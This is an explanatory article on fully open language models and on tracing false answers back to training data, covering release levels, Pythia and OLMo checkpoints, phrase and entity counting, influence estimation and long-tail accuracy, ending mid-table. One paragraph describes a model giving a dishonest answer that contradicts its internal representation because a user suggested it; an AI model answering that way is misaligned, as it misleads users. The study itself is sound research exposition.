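# Fully open language models and the training-data origins of hallucination

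## What does a fully open model release that Llama and Qwen do not?

Developers of a fully open language model publish its training text, its training code and saved copies of the model from partway through training, as well as its weights. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the model uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Many developers let anyone download the weights, but a much smaller group publishes the rest. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, and Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has released those of many of its Qwen models, but neither has published the text used to train them. The best-known fully open models are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and the OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). When one of these models gives a false answer,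 a researcher can look up what its training text had on the subject.

### From raw text to an assistant

Training runs in stages, and a false answer can originate in any of them. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, attributes most of a model's knowledge to this stage. The largest model in that family was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. When researchers say that a model "read" or "saw" a text, they mean only that the text was in one of the batches.

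Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well write the next question instead of an answer. Some developers then add mid-training, which uses the same next-token objective on a smaller, more selective set of documents. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the model imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then undergoes reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

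A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after a stretch of training to study what changed.

### One wrong answer under four terms

Suppose a user asks a model where the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin was born. The model answers Oxford, where she spent most of her career, but the correct answer is Cairo.

That answer is a hallucination, a generated statement that conflicts with established knowledge. (The word also covers conflict with text in the prompt, as when a model summarising an article writes "Oxford" where the article has "Cairo".) It is also untruthful, since truthfulness is agreement between what a model asserts and how the world is. The two terms differ when a model declines to answer, because "I don't know" is not a hallucination but tells the user nothing true about Hodgkin.

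On the factual test reported in IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* model card, the largest K2-Horizon model has an accuracy of 23% and a "non-hallucination rate" of 74.7%, a measure that favours models which decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has 43% and 7%, so it was more accurate but also far more likely to give a wrong answer when it could have declined. Post-training probably accounts for part of this difference, which a researcher who looked only at the corpus would miss, because the K2-Horizon team ran a separate round of reinforcement learning for following instructions and abstaining.

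An answer is honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true. If the model's internal activity marks Cairo as the birthplace but the output is Oxford, perhaps because the user had suggested Oxford, the answer is dishonest. If the internal activity also points to Oxford, the answer is honest but wrong. This will often be the case when a model repeats a memorized falsehood, which is a false sentence from its training text.

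Calibration is a property of many answers together. Collect all the claims to which a model gives probability $p$; the model is calibrated if a share $p$ of them is true, or

$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

One in ten claims made with a confidence of 0.9 should turn out false, so that level of confidence in Oxford is not a fault on its own. It is a fault if four in ten such claims are false. The confidence can be the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer or a figure it writes out ("I am 90% sure"), and the two can differ.

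### Levels of release

At the most closed level, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send prompts through an interface (API). A Reuters report carried by CNA places OpenAI and Anthropic at this level. The report says neither company offers its models for download or discloses the data used to train them. An outsider can notice that the Oxford answer is wrong and rephrase the question, but can do little else.

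A weights-only release, also called open-weight, goes much further. A researcher can run the model privately, compute the exact probability of Cairo as well as Oxford, inspect the internal activity and train the model further, but cannot examine the training corpus. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) includes a table of model characteristics that describes Qwen3's training data only as web text, code, mathematics and multilingual data, but names a dataset for OLMo 2 that anyone can download.

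Some models fall in between, with public weights and post-training data but a base model trained on an undisclosed corpus. Ai2's Tülu 3 is the standard example. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares three successive Tülu versions with Meta's own assistant, all built on the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters (weights). Ai2 publishes the Tülu datasets, so a researcher can check whether any post-training example said Hodgkin was born in Oxford, but what the base model had learned before that remains unknown. Ettinger and colleagues point to a problem this creates for reinforcement-learning research. If a hidden corpus already contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can seem to work as well as real ones, and nobody outside the company can rule out that explanation.

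A fully open model comes with its weights, training corpus, training code and intermediate checkpoints, though the label is used somewhat loosely. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement defines a base model as fully open if its training data, code and weights are public, without mentioning checkpoints. The stricter definition is more useful here because checkpoints matter for tracing a false answer.

Companies move between these levels. Meta's Llama models had up to 405 billion parameters, and Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Meta then turned to closed models. On 10 August 2026 it released downloadable weights for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, a step The Indian Express called a partial return in *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta disclosed little about the training data beyond saying that it mixed synthetic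 and organic text in more than 100 languages. Business Standard's *Muse Glimmer 30B* article reports that pretraining drew on the outputs of Muse Spark, a larger Meta model, through logit distillation, in which the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities for each next token. Even a complete copy of the corpus would therefore leave Muse Spark unexamined as a source of error.

In August 2026, Alibaba offered downloadable weights for its flagship Qwen3.8-Max and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). But in November it kept the weights of its next flagship closed, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised smaller versions of the series soon. So "Qwen" now covers both weights-only and API-only models.

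### From the Pile to Olmicro

Models with public training data existed before 2023, but they were poorly suited to studying how training unfolds. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted the checkpoints that existing model families offered for every model size: 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM and two for OPT. They trained their own models, also called Pythia, on the Pile, a curated collection of English text that was then freely available. They built eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained each size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. They saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models, or 2,464 in all. Ten of the 154 fall within the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest.

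Ai2 followed with OLMo and its own corpus, Dolma. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the second generation's sizes as 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2's *OLMo 2* page gives up to 6 trillion training tokens for the largest. Olmo 3 appeared in November 2025 with a new corpus, Dolma 3, and with versions that write out their reasoning before they answer. It matters for the study of hallucination partly because it is a strong model. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model comes close to Qwen 3 at the same size after about a sixth as many training tokens. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. A finding about false answers is therefore more likely to carry over to a model that people would use if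 it comes from Olmo 3 than if it comes from Pythia, though it still may not.

K2-Horizon, a model family built by the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, took full openness to a much larger scale. MBZUAI (2026) announced six models on 3 September 2026, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and described all of them as fully open from that day. The early model card for the largest listed only the final weights as available, with intermediate checkpoints, data and training code still to come. The later technical report lists these too, including 68 checkpoints for that model. The report provides the pretraining data itself, but for mid-training and post-training it provides only the programs that generated the data. Rerunning those programs may produce similar text, but probably not the same sentences, which are needed to trace a particular false answer.

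The newest release, Olmicro, goes back to small models. Ai2 published it on 30 November 2026 as a successor to Pythia for researchers with modest hardware. It includes five base models that share one recipe, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

| Family | Corpus | Parameters | Intermediate checkpoints | Withheld | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Undisclosed; up to 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 | Up to 405 billion | None; finished base and assistant models only | Corpus, checkpoints | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
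| Qwen | Undisclosed | Up to 2.4 trillion (Qwen4-Max) | None; for Qwen 3 32B, no base model either | Corpus, checkpoints; for Qwen4-Max also the weights | Stan; Ettinger and colleagues |
| Pythia | The Pile; about 300 billion tokens of training | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | Nothing at release | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo 1 | Dolma | 1 and 7 billion | Released | Nothing from the training pipeline | *Agentic Large Language Models* |
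| OLMo 2 | Public; up to 5 or 6 trillion tokens | 1 to 32 billion | Released | Nothing from the training pipeline | Ai2 |
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3; about 6 trillion tokens | 7 and 32 billion | Released for all stages | Nothing from the training pipeline | Ettinger and colleagues |
| K2 Horizon | Public; 5 to 22 trillion tokens in pretraining | 0.9 to 375 billion | 380 in total | Mid- and post-training data, in place of which there are programs to regenerate them | *K2-Horizon* |
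| Olmicro | Public; 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens in pretraining | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 in total | Nothing announced; base models only | Ai2 |

### What the order of the data adds

Researchers can use a public corpus to check whether a text was available to the model. With Pythia, they can also find out when the model was trained on it. Biderman and colleagues trained every model size on the same batches in the same order, and they published a script that rebuilds each batch. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. After the first steps, they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 batches.

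Suppose, then, that Hodgkin's birthplace occurs in just one document, and that this document stands in batch 70,400. The checkpoint at step 70,000 has not read it; the one at step 71,000 has. The researcher puts the same question to both and computes

$$\Delta = \log p_{71{,}000}(\text{Cairo}) - \log p_{70{,}000}(\text{Cairo}).$$

A positive $\Delta$ suggests that the model learned from the document but does not prove it. The model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens between the two checkpoints, and any of them could have changed $\Delta$, so a careful test also measures $\Delta$ for comparable facts that did not occur in the interval. Later checkpoints show whether the gain lasts. The smaller and larger Pythia models were trained on the document at the same step, so the same test can be run across sizes. If the model already answers Cairo at step 70,000, it learned the fact elsewhere, and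 the search that found only one document missed a paraphrase.

Biderman and colleagues used the fixed order to test whether a passage's place in training affects the chance that the model memorizes it, and found no effect. Memorized passages occurred at a steady average rate throughout training, as in a Poisson process. This result covers only verbatim recall, and training order may still affect facts that the model states in its own words.

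They also retrained the model on altered data. In one experiment they changed most of the masculine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training to feminine ones, and a measure of gender bias fell. This is stronger evidence than a count, since only the pronouns differed between the runs. Researchers could test a fact the same way, by deleting the sentences about Cairo, retraining the model and asking it again. The main limit is cost. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of computing time for Olmo 3 32B at about $2.75 million, whereas pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on one machine with eight processors.

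Even in a fully open release, the downloadable corpus can differ from the text the model was trained on. Pythia's tokenizer splits the Pile into 334 billion tokens, but training stopped near 300 billion, so the standard models were never trained on about a tenth of it. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion tokens, and the models trained on it made about one and a half passes, so many documents were used twice. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released both a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the training mix of about 6 trillion drawn from it, which can repeat documents. An exposure count, the number of times a fact or phrase occurs in training, therefore has to come from the mix or, better still, from the training batches.

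### Where a wrong answer can come from

With those batches, a researcher can count how often the training text gave Hodgkin's birthplace as Cairo and how often as Oxford, and compare both counts with the model's answer of Oxford.

If both numbers are zero, the fact was not in the training data and the model produced something plausible instead. Many sentences about Hodgkin's career mention Oxford, so a next-token predictor tends to favour it. A missing birthplace is unlikely for Hodgkin herself, since any corpus that includes an encyclopaedia will have it, but is usual for a country doctor of her generation. Rephrasing the question will not help, because the model never learned the answer.

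The count for Cairo may instead be exactly one, which makes the fact a monofact. Training on that one document may have raised the probability of Cairo without lifting it above that of Oxford. Without access to the training data, this case looks the same as one where the fact was absent from it, even though one more document might have been enough for the model to answer Cairo.

If the training text instead gave Cairo hundreds of times and the model still answers Oxford, the fault is probably in recall. The same model will often answer Cairo when the question is worded differently, or pick it from a list. Changing the prompt or post-training looks more promising here than adding more documents about Hodgkin.

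The last possibility is that a page in the training data wrongly gave Oxford as the birthplace, and the model reproduced the error. In that case the learning worked, and the fix is to clean the corpus. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, so a false sentence in such a corpus may be an earlier model's hallucination.

In real cases, the training documents will often disagree. If forty give Cairo and three give Oxford, the counts alone do not show which documents produced the model's answer. Comparing checkpoints narrows down the cause. If the base model answers Cairo and the finished assistant answers Oxford, the change came after pretraining, regardless of the three incorrect pages. With Llama or Qwen, a researcher can ask the question in a hundred wordings and examine the model's internal activity each time, but cannot count the documents that give each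 answer. With Olmo 3, the researcher can get both counts, provided they can find every mention of one chemist's birthplace among six trillion tokens.

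## How can a model's statement be looked up in trillions of words?

Reading six trillion tokens for each question would take far too long, so every practical method does most of the processing in advance. A phrase count establishes only that the words were in the corpus. The most ambitious method, influence estimation, is meant to measure how far a document pushed the model towards its answer, but it is also the least reliable.

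### Counting exact phrases

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine of the same name that counts a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase is two tokens long or a thousand. The engine uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there.

Take a corpus of two sentences, "Hodgkin was born in Cairo" and "Hodgkin worked in Oxford", and treat each word as one token. There are nine words, so there are nine places where a phrase can begin. In alphabetical order they are:

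| Place in the list | Begins at word | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | born in Cairo Hodgkin worked in Oxford |
| 2 | 5 | Cairo Hodgkin worked in Oxford |
| 3 | 1 | Hodgkin was born in Cairo Hodgkin worked in Oxford |
| 4 | 6 | Hodgkin worked in Oxford |
| 5 | 4 | in Cairo Hodgkin worked in Oxford |
| 6 | 8 | in Oxford |
| 7 | 9 | Oxford |
| 8 | 2 | was born in Cairo Hodgkin worked in Oxford |
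| 9 | 7 | worked in Oxford |

The middle column is the suffix array. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase in one unbroken block. "Hodgkin" fills places 3 and 4, so its count is two. "Born in Oxford" would fall between places 1 and 2, but no entry begins with those words, so its count is zero. The engine finds the ends of a block by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. In the real index, a marker separates documents, so a phrase cannot begin in one and end in the next.

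The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the sorted list. For RedPajama, a public imitation of the first Llama's training data, the index filled 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one large machine. A table of every five-token phrase in the same corpus would have needed 28 terabytes and could not have counted longer phrases. Liu and colleagues also indexed the Pile, Dolma and C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

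Dividing one count by another gives the share of cases in which a word follows a phrase. In the two-sentence corpus,

$$\frac{\text{count}(\text{in Oxford})}{\text{count}(\text{in})} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{\text{count}(\text{born in Oxford})}{\text{count}(\text{born in})} = \frac{0}{1}.$$

A model that only memorized its corpus would give exactly these probabilities. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested how closely the Pythia models match them, using phrases of many lengths and frequencies from the Pile. For about 20% of the phrases, the model's probabilities were almost identical to the shares in the corpus, but for many others they were far apart. Larger models and longer training generally brought the two closer, but the match was poor for common phrases with many possible continuations, presumably including "was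 born in". Chance does not explain the gap, because larger Pythia models trained from different random starting points differed less from each other than from the corpus. So even a perfect count of "Hodgkin was born in Oxford" does not determine the probability that the model gives to Oxford.

### Tracing a whole answer

With infini-gram, the researcher has to choose which phrase to search for. OLMoTrace, a tool in Ai2's public demo, takes a complete answer and selects the phrases automatically. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *OLMoTrace*.

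For each position in the answer, the tool first finds the longest stretch of text starting there that appears word for word in the training data. This takes only one search per position, as the small table above shows. A search for "born in Oxford" lands next to "born in Cairo", and no entry in the corpus shares more opening words with the search phrase than the better match of its two neighbours. The longest match is therefore "born in". The tool then discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one, runs past the end of a sentence or cuts a word in half.

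Most of the remaining stretches are commonplace, so a filter keeps only the least likely ones. It scores each stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. Four tokens that each make up a hundredth of the corpus score $10^{-8}$, while two that each occur once in a million score $10^{-12}$, so the shorter stretch ranks ahead. The tool keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 stretches for an answer of average length. Liu and colleagues tried keeping the longest stretches instead and got less relevant documents.

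The tool then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more, and merges overlapping stretches into a single highlight. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The query is the user's question together with the model's answer.

The whole process took an average of 4.46 seconds over 98 conversations, searching 3.2 billion documents that cover every training stage of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3. The first document shown averaged 1.82, and the first five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the first documents scored at least 2, meaning they were on the right topic. A human expert had rated an earlier version slightly higher than GPT-4o did. The ratings measure only topic, so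 a page on Hodgkin's laboratory in Oxford would score well even if it gave her birthplace as Cairo. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

Still, a match can be a strong lead. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes a case in which the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the wording in post-training examples. The matching text began with "my last update in August 2023" and continued into an apology for having no real-time information. A match that long and specific is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ai2 then removed texts with cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. Retraining the 13-billion-parameter model without the matching examples and asking it again would directly test whether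 they caused the error.

### Counting facts instead of phrases

A text search for "Hodgkin was born in Cairo" would miss "Dorothy Crowfoot, a native of Cairo", which gives the same fact under her maiden name. One remedy is entity linking, in which a program replaces each name in the corpus with an identifier for the person or place it refers to. Both of Dorothy Hodgkin's names get the same identifier, and the physiologist Alan Hodgkin gets a different one. The researcher then writes the fact as a triple, such as (Dorothy Hodgkin, place of birth, Cairo). The fact's exposure count is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the object.

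A version that takes less computation needs only a search index. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents tools for ten corpora, including the Pile, C4 and RedPajama. Its search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, as a book's index lists pages. A query can combine these lists, as in (Hodgkin OR Crowfoot) AND Cairo. Without entity linking, this query also returns pages about Hodgkin lymphoma in Egypt.

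The tools also showed that much of the text is repeated. More than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama are duplicates. The Pile has so many partly because its makers deliberately oversampled some sources. Twenty documents that connect Hodgkin with Oxford may therefore be one page copied twenty times. All twenty count toward the model's exposure, because it trained on each copy, but they are only one source for anyone measuring how widespread an error was.

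A bigger problem is that two names can appear in the same document for many reasons. Hodgkin and Oxford will occur together far more often than Hodgkin and Cairo, but hardly any of the pages that mention Hodgkin and Oxford will concern her birth. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, counted passages that mention both names, but for a stricter test they used a second language model to judge whether a passage supports the fact. A manual check of that model's judgments found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. Just over half of its mistakes involved passages that implied a fact without quite stating it, and people might well disagree about those too.

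### Estimating what moved the model

A document can be in the corpus without affecting an answer, for instance because the model had already learned the fact from other documents. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, a method that estimates this effect from the training process.

Let $d$ be a training example and $a$ the answer under investigation. The loss $L_t(a)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer at step $t$ of training, so a lower loss means a more probable answer. The gradient $g_t(a)$ lists how quickly this loss rises as each weight increases, and $g_t(d)$ is the same list for the training example. When training uses $d$ at step $t$, it moves the weights $w_t$ against the gradient of $d$, with a small step size $\eta_t$:

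$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t(d).$$

If the step is small, the loss on the answer falls by approximately

$$L_t(a) - L_{t+1}(a) \approx \eta_t\, g_t(d) \cdot g_t(a).$$

The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the example and the answer pull the weights in the same direction, the total is positive and training on the example made the answer more likely. The influence of $d$ is the sum of these terms over all the steps that used it. Since developers do not keep the weights from every step, the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints instead:

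$$\text{influence of } d \text{ on } a \approx \sum_{c=1}^{k} \eta_c\, g_c(d) \cdot g_c(a).$$

Suppose a model has just two weights, one score for Cairo and one for Oxford, and gives Cairo a probability of 0.3 and Oxford 0.7. For the answer "Oxford", the gradient is $(0.3, -0.3)$. A training sentence that ends in "Cairo" has the gradient $(-0.7, 0.7)$, and the dot product is $-0.42$, so training on that sentence makes the answer less likely. For a sentence that ends in "Oxford", the dot product is $+0.18$. "Hodgkin taught in Oxford" gets the same 0.18 as "Hodgkin was born in Oxford" because a model this small cannot distinguish the two contexts. A real language model can, but it uses many of the same weights for both, so some of the effect probably remains.

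TracIn measures how much the loss fell when training used the document, while influence functions, an older method, approximate what would happen if the developer deleted the document and retrained the model. The two can disagree. If a hundred pages give the same birthplace, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they taught the model the fact. Pruthi and colleagues consider the deletion test inferior for this reason. Influence functions also require the inverse of a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 64 quintillion entries, so in practice researchers replace the matrix with a much simpler one.

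TracIn avoids the matrix but has other weaknesses. Its derivation assumes that each training step uses a single example and the simplest form of gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Pythia, for example, trained on 1,024 sequences at every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that using only some of the checkpoints may reduce accuracy further. The choice of checkpoint also matters, and a weights-only release provides only the last one. In a small image classifier, Pruthi and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did, because the gradients had become small by the end.

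### Do the most influential texts state the fact?

Chang and colleagues extended influence estimates to the scale of pretraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Full gradients for every passage would take too much space to store, so their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. It also scales the gradients to equal length, which stops long, irrelevant passages from dominating, and gives less weight to whatever is common to all questions of the same form. Even compressed, the index filled 87 terabytes. At the same passage length, an index for Olmo 3's six trillion tokens would fill more than three petabytes.

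They then used several methods to retrieve passages for 5,415 facts. They checked whether any of the ten passages each method ranked highest supported the fact, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became after the finished model took one more training step on one of them.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
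| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient product without TrackStar's main corrections | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Ordinary word search was much better at finding texts that state the fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding texts that influence the model. The most influential texts are often not those that state the fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to contain the fact raised the answer's probability less than those TrackStar selected (0.52% against 0.90%). Measuring influence with an extra training step favours TrackStar somewhat, because the step follows the finished model's gradient, which TrackStar also compares. This measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect when the model first trained on it.

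Many of the influential passages seem to strengthen a general expectation. For the question of which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the top passage was a record listing for an orchestra in Amsterdam. Others support a fact indirectly, as when the model gave Dutch as a poet's native language and the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some are noise, such as a podcast announcement for the question of where Cadillac was founded. As models grew and trained for longer, more of the passages TrackStar chose stated the fact. The gap had not closed in the largest model tested, but it may be smaller in today's models.

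The same method can trace a wrong answer. When asked what language the word "Présent" is in, the model answered English, and one of the highest-scoring passages was a website notice that repeated "only available in English". A text search for "Présent" would not have found this notice. It may well have made the model more likely to answer "English" to any question about languages, but Chang and colleagues also suspect that repetitive passages score highly simply because their gradients add up.

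Two benchmarks have since compared such methods more widely. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested them on choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best on every task, and on some tasks simple baselines did as well or better. They also argue that earlier tests of fact tracing favoured word search because the question and the supporting text used the same words, so they added a version with paraphrases to remove that overlap. BM25's lead in the table above may be partly due to such overlap, as Chang and colleagues concede.

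In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about things that do not exist, so that they would know the correct source of each answer. They trained models on the articles and then tested whether different methods could identify which article lay behind each response. A method that combines text search with the model's internal activity beat the best pure text search in most of their tests. When they disguised the questions, a ranking model trained for the task placed the right article in the top ten 13.2 percentage points more often, on average, than the best baseline. Real facts are harder to trace, since a birthplace that occurs on hundreds of pages has no single source.

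Retraining without the document would be the surest check, but Jiao and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical, and even the usual approximation takes hundreds of training runs. A common compromise is to find candidates by word search and compute gradients only for those. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* to study the confidence that models state. They compare groups of documents because scores for single documents are noisy and sometimes predict the effect of retraining poorly. However, the word search would never find a text like the "only available in English" notice.

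### One false answer, four searches

Suppose a model answers "Dorothy Hodgkin was born in Oxford", and its corpus has only five relevant documents, all invented here:

- A: "Dorothy Hodgkin was born in Cairo in 1910."
- B: "Dorothy Crowfoot, a native of Cairo, studied chemistry."
- C: "Dorothy Hodgkin taught chemistry in Oxford."
- D: "My aunt Dorothy was born in Oxford."
- E: "Dorothy Hodgkin heads the list of Oxford-born laureates."

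Document E contains the error that the model repeated.

| Method | Result | Tempting conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | "Hodgkin was born in Cairo" once (A), "Hodgkin was born in Oxford" never | The corpus was correct and the model failed to recall it |
| Long verbatim matches | "Dorothy Hodgkin was born in" (A) and "was born in Oxford" (D) | The model copied the sentence |
| Linked entities | Two documents with Cairo (A, B), two with Oxford (C, E) | The corpus was evenly divided |
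| Influence estimate | C, D and E probably favour Oxford, A and B oppose it | Whichever document ranks first is the source |

The exact count misses B and E because their wording differs, so it understates how often the corpus contains both the right answer and the error. If both verbatim matches survive the filter, OLMoTrace merges them because they overlap, and highlights the whole false sentence even though no document contains it. One match comes from a page with the correct birthplace and the other from a page about somebody's aunt. Entity linking finds B and E but also counts C, which is only about where Hodgkin worked. The influence estimate includes E among the possible sources, but D could easily outrank it because D contains the phrase "born in Oxford".

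None of the four would do well with a fact that the corpus only implies. If one page gave Hodgkin's date of birth and another placed her mother in Cairo that month, a reader could work out the birthplace. A phrase search would not find the birthplace, and a count of linked entities would miss it unless one of the pages named both Hodgkin and Cairo. An influence estimate might identify either page, but would not show that the two together imply the birthplace.

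Tracing a statement this way also requires an index of the text on which the model trained. OLMoTrace meets this requirement because Ai2 built its index from the models' own data for every training stage. Elazar and colleagues note that for six of the ten corpora they indexed, the associated model trained on a different version or on private data. Even an index of the Pile includes text that the standard Pythia models did not train on, about a tenth of the corpus. Meta has not disclosed Llama's corpus, so RedPajama can at best serve as a proxy corpus, a public one searched in its place. Llama may have trained on a false sentence whether or not it appears in RedPajama.

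## Do models hallucinate more about facts they rarely read?

Models get questions about rare facts wrong much more often than questions about common ones. The pattern holds for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and OLMo, three model families whose training text researchers can search. A retraining experiment suggests that a lack of training documents about those facts is part of the cause. But a model trained on little text about a subject can decline to answer instead of answering wrongly, and whether it does probably depends more on post-training than on the corpus.

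### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linker over five public corpora. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" When they read 300 of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant, so a count of 100 represents roughly 33 documents that give the answer. They discarded questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, so their results cover rare facts but not absent ones.

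On TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions, the largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with around ten relevant training documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The GPT-Neo models, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, followed a similar curve. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so a small model can miss even a fact that appears very often in its training data.

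Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention Dante and with the number that mention Florence. But among questions whose two names appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicts accuracy, so the fame of either name alone does not explain the curve.

To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that contained both the name in a chosen question and the name in its answer, and trained a second model on the rest. Both models did poorly on questions that had few documents to begin with, but the second did much worse than the first on questions that had many. The deletion removed about 30% of C4 and shortened training by as much, which made the second model slightly worse overall, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

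So models need those documents. The experiment shows less about how many they need, because it cut every count to zero. Cutting 10,000 documents to 100 would have tested how accuracy changes with the number of documents. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes much of what C4 contains about Dante, including facts that might have helped a model guess his birthplace.

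On a second question set, Natural Questions, BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of model size ($R^2 = 0.98$). Extending the line to human accuracy gives the paper's best-known number, more than $10^{18}$ parameters, which is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. (The paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$.) This forecast deserves little weight because it extends a line fitted to one model family far beyond the data and assumes that developers change nothing except size.

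More web text may not help much either. Counts from any two of the five corpora had a rank correlation of at least 0.87, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others. Supplying relevant text with the question worked much better. When Kandpal and colleagues added three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, GPT-Neo improved at every frequency, most of all on rare facts.

### How early the pattern appears

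Kandpal and colleagues tested finished models, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 1.7, at successive training checkpoints. They asked it for 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages and counted the documents in Dolma that contain both the subject and the answer of each fact.

After 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, the logarithm of the count was only weakly correlated with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was 0.95 by step 30,000 (about 125 billion tokens) and 0.93 at step 400,000 (about 1.7 trillion tokens). In English, the model already recalled about 80% of the facts at step 50,000, and the next 1.5 trillion tokens added very little, at least for facts as well known as these.

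A correlation of 0.93 may suggest that frequency settles almost everything, but it presumably describes averages over facts with similar counts. Single facts are much harder to predict. Liu and colleagues looked for the count in each language that best separates the facts the model recalled from those it did not:

| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Recalled facts below the threshold |
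|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Greek | 483 | 84% | 190 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

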